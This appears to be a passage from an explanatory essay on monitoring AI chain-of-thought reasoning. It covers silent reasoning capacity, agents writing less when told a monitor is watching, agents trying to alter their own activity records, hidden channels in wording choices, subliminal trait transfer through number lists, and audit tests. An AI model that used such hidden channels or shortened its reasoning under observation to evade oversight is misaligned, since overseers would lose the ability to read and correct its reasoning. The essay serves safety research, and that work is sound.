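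*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a wider range of tasks and gives a separate, less precise estimate of roughly the same size. It puts the task length at which the model succeeds half the time without written reasoning between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same group had used data up to April 2026 to predict that models would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

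METR's result was reassuring about reasoning that a model can't do without writing it out, but models can now do more of the reasoning an overseer cares about silently. A doctor would need only a few minutes to make a recommendation based on ten clinical findings, and a current model may well be able to make it without writing anything. The explanation it writes could then have as little effect on the answer as the explanations for the easy science questions did in 2023.

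OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined what makes written reasoning easier or harder to monitor, using two indirect measures. The first was how much a model can do without written reasoning, which increased as models got better at predicting text in their initial training and with some changes in architecture. The second was how well a model can control the content of its reasoning, which reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase. OpenAI cautions that neither measure is a perfect stand-in for monitorability, but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

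The first finding is awkward for developers because better prediction is the main aim of initial training. draganover (2026) argues from a collection of evidence that the link is consistent, in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. The post also cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a *looped* model, which passes its activations through the same layers more than once. If so, it can do more successive steps before it has to write anything, which would weaken the limit that makes written reasoning informative.

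AISI also found, according to 凤凰网, that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, so an auditor can't assume that reasoning collected in a test resembles reasoning in use.

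AISI still considers monitoring the written reasoning useful, particularly for behaviour that requires long reasoning or is hard to hide. OpenAI reported cases in which its agents tried to alter their own activity records but their reasoning remained transparent. However, AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Developers may be able to train models to produce reasoning that is easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, measured by mutual information. It needs no labels or monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, and monitorability improved in all three.

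Like any measure of information, the reward doesn't specify who must be able to read the text, so a private code that perfectly predicted the output would score as well as a clear argument. The improvement in actual monitoring suggests that this training mostly produced text that others could read, but someone would have to keep checking that the text stayed readable.

### Making the text a real bottleneck

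One way to keep a model from bypassing its written reasoning is to break a question into smaller ones and have the model answer each without access to the rest. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) calls this *factored decomposition*. When the researchers corrupted the written steps, the final answer changed most often with this method and least often with ordinary reasoning.

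In 2023, Lyu and colleagues proposed a stricter method, in which the model translates the question into a computer program and ordinary software runs it. The program then fully determines the answer, and a person can read every line. The reader still can't see why the model wrote that program, and, as Young notes, the method doesn't work for open-ended questions that can't be translated into code.

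A language model can also have the kind of concept bottleneck described earlier. To sort customer complaints, for example, it could first score each message for concepts such as "mentions a refund" and then choose a category from the scores alone. These scores can leak information in the same ways as an image classifier's. The design is harder to apply to a model that writes free text, because a short list of concepts can't determine every word of a paragraph. Such a model would almost certainly also need a side channel, and an auditor would have to measure how much of the text depended on it.

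The remaining option is to divide the work between two models and pass only text between them. The reader then sees everything the second model receives, but text can carry information beyond its apparent meaning. If a summary has 20 places where two wordings are equally natural, the choices can carry 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million messages, without changing the meaning. Stages trained together can learn to pass information this way, as the selectors and image translators described earlier did. Experiments on *subliminal learning* show that information can also pass through text between models that were not trained together.

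### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without giving it the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training.

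A person could read all 10,000 lists and find nothing about cats. The instruction slightly changes how likely the teacher is to choose certain numbers, and training the student to imitate those choices also shifts the student's preferences. Nief and colleagues cite a study that traced the effect to the places where teacher and student would have chosen different numbers. Leaving those places out of training removed the effect.

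Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when the teacher and student started as the same model. This makes sense if the signal depends on how a particular network happens to store information. A small change that makes a certain number more likely may also make "cat" more likely in one network but not in another with different weights.

The effect is also sensitive to the training method and to the standing instructions that come before each conversation. Nief and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B and LoRA, a common shortcut that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size is set by its *rank*. When the favourite animal was the wolf, the student named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it named them 50.4% of the time at rank 32 but only 22.0% at ranks 16 and 256. The effect disappeared when the team trained all the weights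 instead. A student trained with Qwen's usual standing instructions named wolves at most 19.9% of the time when tested with instructions describing it as ChatGPT, and at most 13.1% with no instructions.

The paper's title calls hidden transfer an artefact of LoRA, which may go slightly too far. Cloud and colleagues also found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models. The newer results show that hidden transfer is unreliable in the public models tested, and that small changes can prevent it.

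Subliminal learning happens when a model trains on text, and reading a message doesn't change a model's weights. The experiments therefore matter for two-stage systems whose second model has trained on the first one's output, which is the text version of sequential training, but they don't show that two finished models exchange hidden messages when one reads the other's summary. Developers might train the second model this way to make it better at using the summaries, and they might build both stages from the same starting model for convenience. These conditions favour transfer, and filtering the text for meaning wouldn't prevent it.

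An auditor of such a system could have a third model paraphrase each summary and count how many decisions change. Replacing the second model with one from a different developer, trained only on ordinary text, would test for a code that depends on the two models' shared origin. Neither test would catch a message carried by the choice of facts. For example, the first model might mention a patient's recent travel only when the records suggest an infection. A paraphrase would keep the mention of travel, and the replacement model might draw the same conclusion from it, because doctors' notes in its training data tend to mention travel for the same reason. To detect this, the auditor would have to add the travel to summaries that omit it, or remove it from those that include it, and see whether the recommendation changes.
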